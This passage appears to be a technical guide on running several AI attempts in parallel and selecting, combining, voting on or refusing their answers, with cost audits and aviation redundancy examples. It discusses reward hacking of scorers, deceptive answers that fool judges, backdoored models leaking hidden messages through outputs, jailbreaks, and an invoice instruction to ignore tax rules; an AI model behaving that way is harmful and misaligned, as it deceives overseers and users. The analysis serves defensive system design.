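The builder can estimate it from one set of answers that have both scores and reliable quality ratings. If q(u) is the average quality of answers at score percentile u, the expected quality with N attempts is

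f(N) = ∫ q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1.

Suppose quality equals the percentile for the lower 95% of scores, but the top 5% are worthless answers that exploit a flaw in the scorer. Expected quality is then 0.45 with one attempt, peaks at 0.62 with four, and falls to 0.39 with 16. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm automates this kind of calculation. It needs reliable ratings only once, so a builder could pay experts or use a model too expensive to run on every request.

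*Soft best-of-N* relies less on the highest score by drawing the winner at random from all the attempts, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, every attempt is equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In a simulation where the scorer misjudged only the top 5% of answers, choosing the best λ raised average quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 attempts. The simulation assumed exact knowledge of the scorer's flaw, which a builder would not have.

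The gain was smaller in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that selection increasingly favoured over-optimistic predictions as the number of candidates grew. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

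Yu and colleagues reduce the scores of unusual answers, since a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual ones, so its prediction error serves as a warning. The system selects the answer with the highest value of

score − λ × prediction error.

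| Selection rule | GSM8K: best N / N = 512 | MATH-500: best N / N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best N / N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward score | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Score with penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty worked well on GSM8K, the source of the network's training questions. On the other two benchmarks, the system did better when it ignored the reward score and chose the most typical answer. The reward model evidently judged answers poorly there, and the penalty only partly corrected for this. Choosing the most typical answer also resembles a vote, so it may discard a rare correct answer.

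*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes a method that adjusts its caution for each question. If many attempts score near the maximum, it chooses more evenly among them, because small differences between top scores are unreliable. If high scores are rare, it favours the top ones more strongly. Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", while Kwa and colleagues use the term for rare, extreme values. In tests with up to 1,024 attempts, the method avoided most of the late decline of ordinary best-of-N and reached higher quality than a rule that was always cautious. The estimate of crowding is noisy with fewer than about 50 attempts, so the method is less suitable for a system that runs only five or ten.

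### Judges that make the routes' mistakes

A judging model can make the same mistake as the routes and so fail on the same inputs. If it wrongly takes the tax rate to be 19%, it will approve a letter with that rate and mark down one with the correct 20%.

Kim and colleagues, whose work on shared errors is described above, also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It also underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions that it got wrong.

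Suppose a route is right on 70% of questions and the judge on 80%, and the judge accepts only answers that match its own. When both are wrong, their answers match 60% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on 6% of questions, and the judge accepts a wrong answer on 3.6% of all questions. If the route also fails on every question the judge gets wrong, both are wrong on 20%, and the judge accepts a wrong answer on 12% of all questions. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the share of the route's wrong answers that it accepts rises from 12% to 40%.

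Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias when judges evaluated written answers. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. In a separate multiple-choice test, the researchers measured how similar each model was to each judge, using

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

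Chance agreement here is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42.

The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy partly explains this, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41%. The comparison is not exact, since a model may do better on written questions than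 on multiple-choice ones, but the bias appeared with all nine judges.

Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough. Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a stronger judge may not be more independent. A builder can measure the overlap by having the judge answer questions that the routes have also answered. Giving the judge information that the routes lack, such as the current tax table, helps more than switching models.

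More specific criteria may also help. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a model to turn a draft answer into a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply to a patient recommends seeing a doctor. These lists worked better for training models on health questions than asking a judge whether an answer matched the draft. On two of three models, they did about as well as criteria written by physicians. But if the draft is wrong, the criteria may require the same mistake. Specific criteria also don't prevent deception, because an attempt can satisfy a judge with a false claim that a source was checked.

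### When a model writes a new answer

Jayalath and colleagues tested synthesis by giving a model eight attempts at a question and asking it to reconcile them into a new answer. On competition mathematics, Qwen 3 4B scored about 85% with this method, compared with 81% for a majority vote among the same attempts. The new answer was right on about 1% of questions where all eight attempts were wrong. In one case, the attempts contained different arithmetic errors, and the model combined the correct steps.

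At most about a quarter of the four-point gain came from exceeding coverage. Most of it came from recognising right answers that the vote had rejected. For this model, the synthesised answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of questions and was right on 86.3% of those, so it replaced a right majority answer on at most 0.7% of questions. The corresponding limit was 1.4% for Gemma 3 4B, which disagreed with the majority more often.

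Most of the improvement depended on having several attempts to compare, rather than on another chance to answer. When the model received only one earlier attempt, accuracy rose from 79% to about 80%. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's revision experiment, by contrast, the number of attempts a model read hardly mattered.

Synthesis also beat every selection method that Jayalath and colleagues tested on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations. GPT-4o graded the answers against physicians' criteria, so the result depends partly on another judging model. The gain over selection was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because an older model is less able to resolve disagreements between attempts.

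Checks on the original results do not cover a result synthesised from them. Two patches may each pass a test suite but fail it when a model combines them. The system should run every available check on the synthesised result and keep the originals in case it fails.

### Debate

In a *debate*, the routes read one another's results, criticise them and revise their own. Like synthesis, this can produce a correct answer that none of the routes had at the start. It can also spread a persuasive mistake, and the routes are no longer independent.

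*From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) compares debate with selection on the task of turning a written business problem into a mathematical optimisation model. It uses two teams of agents, one running on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3. In the selection tests, a judge chose between the two teams' answers. On a set of industrial problems, this gave a worse result than using the DeepSeek-V3 team alone, which scored 71.0%. The combined system scored 65.0% with DeepSeek as the judge and 70.0% with a model specialised in grading reasoning.

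Debate sometimes led to a right answer after both teams had started with wrong ones, which no judge could have achieved by choosing between the initial answers. But exchanging and revising answers takes extra computation, which might have improved the other methods too.

A fair comparison would have to give selection, synthesis and debate the same total amount of computation, including the computation used to read the attempts. Neither of these two experiments does so. Jayalath and colleagues use the same eight attempts for selection and synthesis, but synthesis has to generate an additional long answer, and they do not test debate. The other experiment compares debate with selection but does not include synthesis. The evidence so far supports trying synthesis on tasks where selection leaves many correct parts unused, but it does not support a general ranking of the three methods.

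### Parallel attempts in commercial products

Several companies sell systems that work on one question in parallel. Their announcements describe the general idea but give few details of how the selector works.

Google released Deep Think to subscribers of its Gemini app in August 2025. Google says it generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and can revise or combine them before answering. That description is closer to synthesis than to best-of-N. Google reported that Deep Think scored 87.6% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company had also trained the system to use longer reasoning, so parallel work may explain only part of the difference.

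OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in the same month and said the Pro version thinks longer and uses parallel computation. In OpenAI's own evaluation on more than 1,000 practical questions, outside experts preferred Pro to the ordinary reasoning mode 67.8% of the time, and Pro made 22% fewer major errors. OpenAI did not separate the effect of longer thinking from that of parallel attempts.

xAI's announcement of Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 likewise described parallel computation that considers several hypotheses at once. The more detailed account, in which several agents work separately and then compare notes like a study group, comes from press reports of Elon Musk's launch presentation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, xAI reported 44.4% for Heavy and 38.6% for Grok 4 with tools.

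Perplexity's Model Council, introduced in February 2026, sends a question to three models from different developers. Another model then combines their answers and shows where they agree and disagree, so a user can see a minority answer that a single combined reply might have hidden.

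## Refusing to answer when the routes disagree

Comparing alternative routes can also reveal failures. If two programs calculate different tax totals for the same invoice, at least one is probably wrong, even if nobody can tell which. The system can then *abstain*, meaning it returns no answer or hands the task to a fallback, such as an accountant.

Abstaining helps only if stopping does little harm. An invoicing system can hold an invoice until the next morning, but an aircraft cannot do without its flight controls while someone looks for the fault. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can stop without danger and *fail-operational* if it has to keep working after a fault.

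### Two designs from flight

On an Airbus with electrical flight controls, computers turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris name two requirements for this system in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*: it must not send erroneous signals, and it must remain available. These requirements conflict, since a computer that sends nothing meets the first but not the second.

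Each Airbus flight-control computer contains a command unit and a monitor unit. *Airbus fcs* (Sommerville, 2004) describes these as separate channels with separate hardware and different software, whose results the computer compares. If the results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer cuts itself out, without having to identify which unit was wrong, and another computer takes over. The A340 has three primary and two secondary computers, which use different processors and come from different companies. A single computer can therefore be fail-safe while the aircraft as a whole is fail-operational.

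On NASA's Space Shuttle, by contrast, four computers ran identical software on the same data during launch and landing and compared their outputs. If one disagreed, the other three outvoted it, the crew could switch it off, and the flight continued. The remaining three could outvote a second faulty computer, but the last two could only detect a disagreement.

Since a software mistake would affect all four identical copies, a fifth computer ran backup software that another company had written separately. It did not vote with the other four, which would have outvoted it if they all made the same mistake. It tracked the flight and would take control only if a crew member pressed a button, which no crew had to do in 135 missions.

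The backup did delay the first launch. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned lift-off, it could not synchronise with the other four computers because of a small timing error that arose when engineers started the first of those four. NASA postponed the launch by two days. Stopping was safe on the launch pad, and the only loss was time.

### What two routes can detect

Suppose two routes are each right on 90% of questions, and the system answers only when they agree. The result depends on how often they fail together:

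| Outcome | Independent failures | Mostly shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both right: the system answers | 81% | 86% |
| Only one right: it refuses | 18% | 8% |
| Both wrong, with different answers: it refuses | 0.5% | 1% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer: it answers wrongly | 0.5% | 5% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all answers given | 0.6% | 5.5% |

When the routes fail independently, comparing them cuts wrong answers from 10% of questions to 0.5%, but it also lowers the share of right answers by nine percentage points relative to using either route alone. When most failures are shared, the system refuses half as often but gives ten times as many wrong answers, so a low refusal rate is not evidence of reliability.

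If a question has only one right answer, two routes that disagree cannot both be right. When the routes are equally reliable, picking one succeeds at most half the time. Refusing to answer is therefore better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Correct routes can also disagree, for example through rounding, which causes false alarms. Suppose each of two routes fails once in 10,000 runs, and correct results differ by more than the tolerance once in 1,000. About five out of six alarms will then be false. Airbus's requirement that a difference last for a set time filters out brief mismatches but slows the response to a real fault.

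### How well disagreement between models predicts error

Judging a refusal rule requires knowing both the share of questions it refuses and the share of its remaining answers that are wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that even withholding answers at random lowers a model's hallucination rate, without improving any decision. Two rules are therefore comparable only when they answer the same share of questions. Researchers often call this share "coverage", but the coverage defined earlier concerns whether any route is right.

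*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports both figures for a panel of four models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every question once without seeing the others' answers.

| Benchmark | Wrong with no refusals | All four must agree: refused / wrong among the rest | Three must agree: refused / wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 2.7% | 6.5% / 1.5% | 1.2% / 2.1% |
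| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 4.4% | 15.0% / 0.5% | 5.8% / 1.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 26.6% | 46.6% / 7.5% | 28.2% / 11.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 63.1% | 86.9% / 23.1% | 68.7% / 30.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 54.2% | 52.0% / 29.8% | 22.3% / 44.1% |

On MATH-500, requiring all four routes to agree withholds about 20 of the 22 wrong answers, but also about 55 right ones. On two smaller sets of competition problems, all 16 unanimous answers were right, but with so few answers the true error rate could still be as high as 17%.

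The error rates on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are surprisingly high for models this strong, so problems with formatting or marking may explain part of them. On GPQA, the panel gave 26 unanimous answers, six of which did not match the answer key. Liu found that two of the six were right but worded differently, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". Counting them as correct lowers the error rate from 23% to 15%. In another case, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram.

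A unanimous mistake is invisible to any rule based on agreement. Liu estimates how common such mistakes are from the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the probability q that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. For M models,

P(all give the same wrong answer) = qᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ],

where p is the probability of success on a question and E is the average over questions. If p follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the average is the product of ((1 − a)b + j)/(b + j) for j from 0 to M − 1, with b = 1/ρ − 1.

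For four models with a = 0.8, q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 1.7% of questions, compared with 0.04% if errors were independent. On MMLU-Pro, it predicted 41% but the actual figure was 14%, because questions with ten options often have several popular wrong answers. A version that allows for this predicted 15.5%, but it used the popularity of wrong answers measured on the same questions.

Disagreement also helps predict errors in code. Liu ran the four models' programs for the 164 HumanEval+ programming tasks on shared inputs and compared the outputs. The chosen program passed the tests 95% of the time when all four programs behaved alike, and 53% of the time when they did not. The system could refuse the 17 disputed tasks or use more computation on them.

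### When one model agrees with itself

Repeated answers from one model can agree strongly and still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its error rate without refusals was 52%, so refusing to answer in the other 23% of cases would have lowered the error rate by only four percentage points.

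The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, did better. Refusing 41% of cases lowered its error rate from 42% to 28%. These models date from early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding reordered them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Shuffling the options between attempts is therefore an easy way to expose some false agreement.

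On 30 competition problems, Liu found that agreement among one model's answers separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than agreement between different models did, although the single model's answers were less accurate.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied unanimous votes, where no disagreement warns of an error. They drew eight answers to each medical question from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 746 votes were unanimous and 100 of those were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of unanimous votes were wrong.

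The system then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model to answer again with that evidence in view. Wrong answers changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and right ones in 3.3% to 5.5%, depending on the test. But right answers are much more common, so at rates in the middle of these ranges, this challenge would change about 20 of the 100 wrong answers on MedQA and 28 of the 646 right ones.

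Wang and colleagues combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, and calibrated the threshold for refusal on questions with known answers. The system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% without refusals. The formal guarantee only limited the error rate to 15%, which the system would have met even by answering every unanimous question. Many of the refusals were therefore due to a shortage of calibration data, and with more data the system could answer about nine in ten unanimous questions.

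The same shortage affects any builder who wants a guarantee. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a builder needs 59 accepted test answers if none are wrong, or 93 if one is. A builder who tries several thresholds on the same questions needs more test answers.

A model's stated confidence is usually a weaker signal than agreement. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement between repeated answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that it better distinguished reliable answers from unreliable ones, but required about ten times as much computation. Ding's smaller comparison, on 50 questions, found no clear winner. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a measure that combined disagreement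 within and between models raised accuracy by more than 1.5 points on two datasets when the system answered 90% of questions.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, need only one answer. A second model reads it, and the system calculates how probable that model finds each token. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the second model's surprise is

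perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 give a perplexity of 10. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters.

### Consensus sampling

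The probabilities that several models give to one output can also support a mathematical guarantee. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. There are k models, and the builder assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which. The algorithm works as follows:

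1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would produce exactly that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest values divided by the mean of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

In one round, the algorithm draws a given output with probability equal to the mean of all its k values, then accepts it with probability equal to the ratio in step 3. The mean of all k values cancels when these two probabilities are multiplied, so the algorithm returns that output with probability equal to the mean of its s lowest values. A bad model can make a harmful output very likely to be drawn, but this makes the ratio correspondingly small.

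Suppose k = 3 and s = 2, and two models each produce a certain harmful output with probability 0.0001, while the third produces it with probability 0.5. Returning the output of a randomly chosen model would release the harmful output with probability 0.167. The algorithm accepts this output only about 0.06% of the time when it is drawn, so the probability of releasing it is 0.0001 in one round and at most 0.001 in ten.

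In general, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any set of harmful outputs, so the builder does not have to define harm in advance. But the bound is useful only for harms that the safe models produce very rarely. If they make an ordinary mistake 20% of the time, the bound for ten rounds is 200%.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on the *overlap* between the safe models. For two models, this is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If one model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the other answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. Increasing the number of rounds from 10 to 44 lowers this limit from 35% to 1%, but raises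 the limit on risk from 10 to 44 times the safe models' average.

Long texts are the main obstacle, because small differences in style accumulate. Suppose two models choose between two equally good wordings at 500 separate points. One model picks the first wording 60% of the time, and the other picks it 40% of the time. The overlap is 0.8 for a single choice but only about 0.000006 for the whole text, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect the algorithm to work better for short, tightly specified outputs, such as a decision or a chemical formula. They also suggest that large models could give hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final output.

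One experiment tested consensus sampling on images for 30 prompts. Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm works as intended, but not whether separately developed models overlap enough.

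The guarantee also limits how much a bad model can leak. The model can only affect which of R outputs from the safe models the system returns, or whether it returns none, so each request leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With three rounds (R = 3), that is 2 bits. An attacker would need at least 34 requests to extract the 67-bit card number, so repeated use weakens the protection.

The algorithm also requires every model to be able to calculate the probability of any proposed output, and many commercial services do not offer this.

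### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often, and that unsafe models can increase abstention by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. It proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, which begins with the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, the algorithm shortlists up to s outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the highest probabilities the models gave it, counting as many as there are presumed unsafe models, and returns the output with the largest sum.

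In simulations, the "safe rate" rose from an average of 12.6% to 77.4%. This rate is the share of all requests that end with an output from a safe model, so it counts every refusal as a failure. Separating refusals from outputs of unsafe models gives a different picture:

| Situation | Original: safe model / refused / unsafe model | Reliable version: safe model / unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 20.4% / 71.8% / 7.8% | 82.9% / 17.1% |
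| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% / 72.5% / 11.7% | 81.5% / 18.5% |
| Unsafe models cooperate | 1.5% / 83.0% / 15.6% | 67.9% / 32.1% |

When fewer than half the models are unsafe, the new version returns an unsafe model's output on more than twice as many requests as the original does. But among the answers given, the share from unsafe models falls from 28% to 17%. On these figures, the original is better for a system that can stop safely, and the new version for one that must always answer.

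The simulations are limited because their unsafe models were altered probability distributions, not real compromised systems. An output drawn from an unsafe model may also be harmless, particularly if the safe models assign it a high probability too.

The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it appears. The new version's limit on risk is the original limit plus the probability that every round fails, multiplied by the chance that the final choice is then harmful. The proof treats this added term as negligible when R is large, but with little overlap nearly every request reaches the final choice for any practical R. With three models, two of them presumed safe, the final choice is the shortlisted output with the highest probability under any single model. A compromised model can give its own output a high probability, so the rule may favour the outputs that the original algorithm was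 built to suppress.

### Routes under attack

An attacker can search for inputs that make every route fail. If one input in a million does this, an ordinary user will probably never enter it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. How often routes fail together on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together under attack.

Different routes hinder an attacker only if the same attack does not work on all of them. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of fooling any one of three routes, independently, and the system answers only when all three agree. One attempt in 1,000 then succeeds. About 27% of attempts fool one or two routes, and the resulting disagreement raises an alarm, so an attacker would typically trigger hundreds of alarms before succeeding. If an attack that fools one route always fools the others, one attempt in ten succeeds and there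 are no alarms.

Kalai and colleagues apply this reasoning to two kinds of attack. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. If consensus sampling needs two of three models to be safe, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two. A *jailbreak* is an input that bypasses a model's safety training, and some jailbreaks work on many models regardless of who trained them. Consensus sampling offers little protection against those because the models it relies on are no longer safe for that input.

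An attacker can also exploit refusal. In a pair that answers only when both routes agree, one compromised route can block every answer by disagreeing. This is a nuisance for an invoicing system that can fall back on an accountant, but it can be dangerous in a system that has to keep working.

Anything the routes share can make them fail in the same way, despite their differences. If three models read an invoice that contains an instruction to ignore the tax rules, all three may follow it. Using models from separate suppliers does not help if they were all trained on the same tampered data. A builder can estimate the remaining protection by collecting attacks that succeed against one route and counting how many also succeed against the others.

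## Testing the whole system and counting its cost

A system that runs several routes can work as designed and still not be worth the extra resources, because its best route might do as well alone, or better if given the system's total budget. An audit checks this by running the whole system and both simpler alternatives on the same cases and comparing the results.

### The audit procedure

1. Set aside test cases with known answers that nobody has used to build the routes, choose them or tune the selector. Include plenty of hard cases and label them.
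2. Run each route alone on every case, with the tools and time limit it will have in service. Count a crash or a missed deadline as a failure.
3. Record the outcomes in a table with one row per case and one column per route, along with the tokens, money and time each run used.
4. From this table, calculate how many failures each pair of routes shares, how many chance would predict, and the coverage.
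5. Run the real selector on the stored results. Count separately the cases where no route was right and those where the selector passed over a right result.
6. Compare the system with the route that did best on earlier data, then with that same route given the system's whole budget.

Adding hard cases to the test set makes the overall error rate misleading unless the builder corrects for the extra hard cases. Suppose hard cases make up 30% of the test set but only 5% of real work, and the system fails on 20% of hard cases and 3% of ordinary ones. Its error rate is 8.1% on the test set but about 3.9% in real work.

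If the system writes its own tests, the builder can further split the selector's errors by cause. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) distinguishes between tests that cannot tell right programs from wrong ones and a selection rule that makes poor use of the test results. On BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, weak tests were the main obstacle. On LiveCodeBench, the models often produced no correct program even after many attempts, so better tests alone would not have been enough.

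The last step needs a rule for what counts as the same budget. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) recommends logging six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, separate attempts and calls to outside tools. The evaluator decides which to match before seeing any results. They can then claim a gain only if the system beats an alternative that used at least as much of each matched resource. An alternative that did equally well with no more of any matched resource is enough to rule out a gain.

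Many published results depend on what the system is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a system of several communicating models beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts, though most of those 53 advantages were small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so they are not a random sample.

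### A worked audit

Suppose three routes, A, B and C, each process the same 1,000 invoices. They fail on 100, 120 and 150 of them. A and B share 60 failures, A and C share 50, B and C share 55, and all three fail on 40. The full breakdown follows from these numbers:

| Routes that fail | Invoices | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 755 | Right |
| Only A | 30 | Right |
| Only B | 45 | Right |
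| Only C | 85 | Right |
| Only A and B | 20 | Fails |
| Only A and C | 10 | Fails |
| Only B and C | 15 | Fails |
| All three | 40 | Fails |

The vote fails on 85 invoices, or 8.5%, compared with 10% for A, the best single route. If the routes failed independently, the three pairs would have 12, 15 and 18 shared failures instead of 60, 50 and 55, and the vote would fail on only 4.1% of invoices.

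A perfect selector would still fail on the 4.0% of invoices that no route gets right. Of the vote's 85 failures, a better selector could prevent 45, slightly more than the 40 that only a better or different route could prevent.

Redundancy effectiveness on single invoices, measured against the average route, is (12.3 − 8.5) / (12.3 − 4.1), or 0.47, but the vote improves on A alone by only 1.5 percentage points.

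Even that gain is uncertain. The vote corrects A on 30 invoices and wrongly overrules it on 15, so the result depends on 45 of the 1,000 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

### When the extra runs pay for themselves

The vote needs N runs where the best route alone needs one. If every run costs the same and the selector costs nothing, the vote pays when

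cost of an error / cost of one run > (N − 1) / (error rate of best route − error rate of vote).

In the audit, this threshold is 2 / 0.015, or about 133 runs. If a run costs €0.10, the vote saves money only if a wrong invoice costs more than about €13. Across the confidence interval for the gain, the threshold ranges from about 70 to about 1,000 runs.

A perfect selector would lower the threshold to 33 runs, because it would prevent six errors per hundred invoices instead of 1.5. A builder can use the difference to decide how much to spend on a better check.

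These thresholds leave out several costs:

- **Waiting.** Suppose all routes must vote and each takes 10 seconds, except for one run in ten that takes 60, and these delays are independent. A single route takes 15 seconds on average, but the system takes about 24.
- **Maintenance.** Every change in the tax rules has to reach every route. If a developer updates one route and forgets the other two, they will outvote it.
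- **The selector's own faults.** If the voting software crashes on 1% of invoices, the system's error rate rises from 8.5% to 9.4%, and the threshold from 133 runs to about 340.
- **The shared specification.** Every route inherits its mistakes, and so may the answers in the test set. Some test cases should therefore come from outside the project, such as invoices that customers successfully disputed.

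Maintenance costs about the same however many invoices the system handles, so voting saves money only above a certain volume. At €0.10 per run and €30 per error, the vote in the audit saves €0.45 in errors per invoice and adds €0.20 in extra runs, for a net saving of €0.25. If maintaining the two extra routes costs €1,000 a month, the company needs to handle 4,000 invoices a month to break even.

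### Spending the same compute on one route

The best single route might also improve if it got the whole computing budget. If A failed on only 80 invoices when given three times its usual computation, which is as much as the vote uses, it would beat the vote.

With a strong model, repeated attempts can require many extra runs for each error they prevent. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), a small study, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500 and used another model to pick the most consistent answer. Accuracy rose from 98% with one attempt to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Ignoring the cost of the second model, going from one attempt to three is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 167 runs. Going from three to fifteen is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 3,000 runs, because the twelve extra attempts add just 0.4 points.

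Harder tasks can justify the expense. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, recorded what GPT-5 cost on several benchmarks, with one attempt and with a vote among five:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Vote among five |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science, 166 questions) | 87.1% for $7.24 | 87.4% for $46.39 |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics, 168 questions) | 29.9% for $33.50 | 33.9% for $116.20 |
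| SWE-bench Lite (software issues, 168 issues) | 43.9% for $14.90 | 57.1% for $286.40 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the gain was much smaller than the variation between runs. On SWE-bench Lite, the vote solved about 22 more issues for an extra $271.50, or roughly $12 each, which is cheap compared with a programmer's time. But the vote cost 19 times as much as one attempt, rather than the roughly five times expected from five runs, and Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best scores they observed across several setups. The two columns may therefore not compare one run of an agent with five runs of the same agent.

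These figures do not compare parallel attempts with one longer attempt. Fortuna and Bertalanič made that comparison on GSM8K, using small models that normally answered before reasoning. Giving one attempt five times as many tokens raised accuracy by 12.4 points, while a vote among five ordinary attempts did not improve it.

Other studies disagree about which approach is better:

| Study | Comparison at a matched token budget | Better approach |
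|---|---|---|
| *The Sequential Edge* (2025) | Successive refinement or a parallel vote, on graduate science questions | Refinement, by 6.6 to 8.9 points |
| *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) | Reasoning or a parallel vote without reasoning, on long step-by-step tasks | Reasoning, by a wide margin |
| *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) | Prompting one attempt to keep thinking or several parallel attempts, on mathematics | Parallel attempts, with about 22% higher accuracy |

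"Longer" means different things in these studies, which may explain part of the conflict. A model can gain a lot from reasoning about a question it hasn't yet thought through, but may gain little from being told to keep thinking once it has an answer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that parallel attempts did better than sequential ones, mainly because later attempts in a sequence tended to copy earlier ones instead of exploring new solutions. It is reasonable to start by letting each route reason enough to finish the task properly, and only then compare extra reasoning with extra routes.

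Debate needs particularly careful accounting, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate attempts would use the same number of tokens as a debate. With K agents, T rounds and answers that make up a share r of the tokens in one attempt, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, this gives 35 attempts, so comparing such a debate with a vote among five attempts would be unfair. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, a five-agent debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate attempts scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the debate used 40% more tokens.

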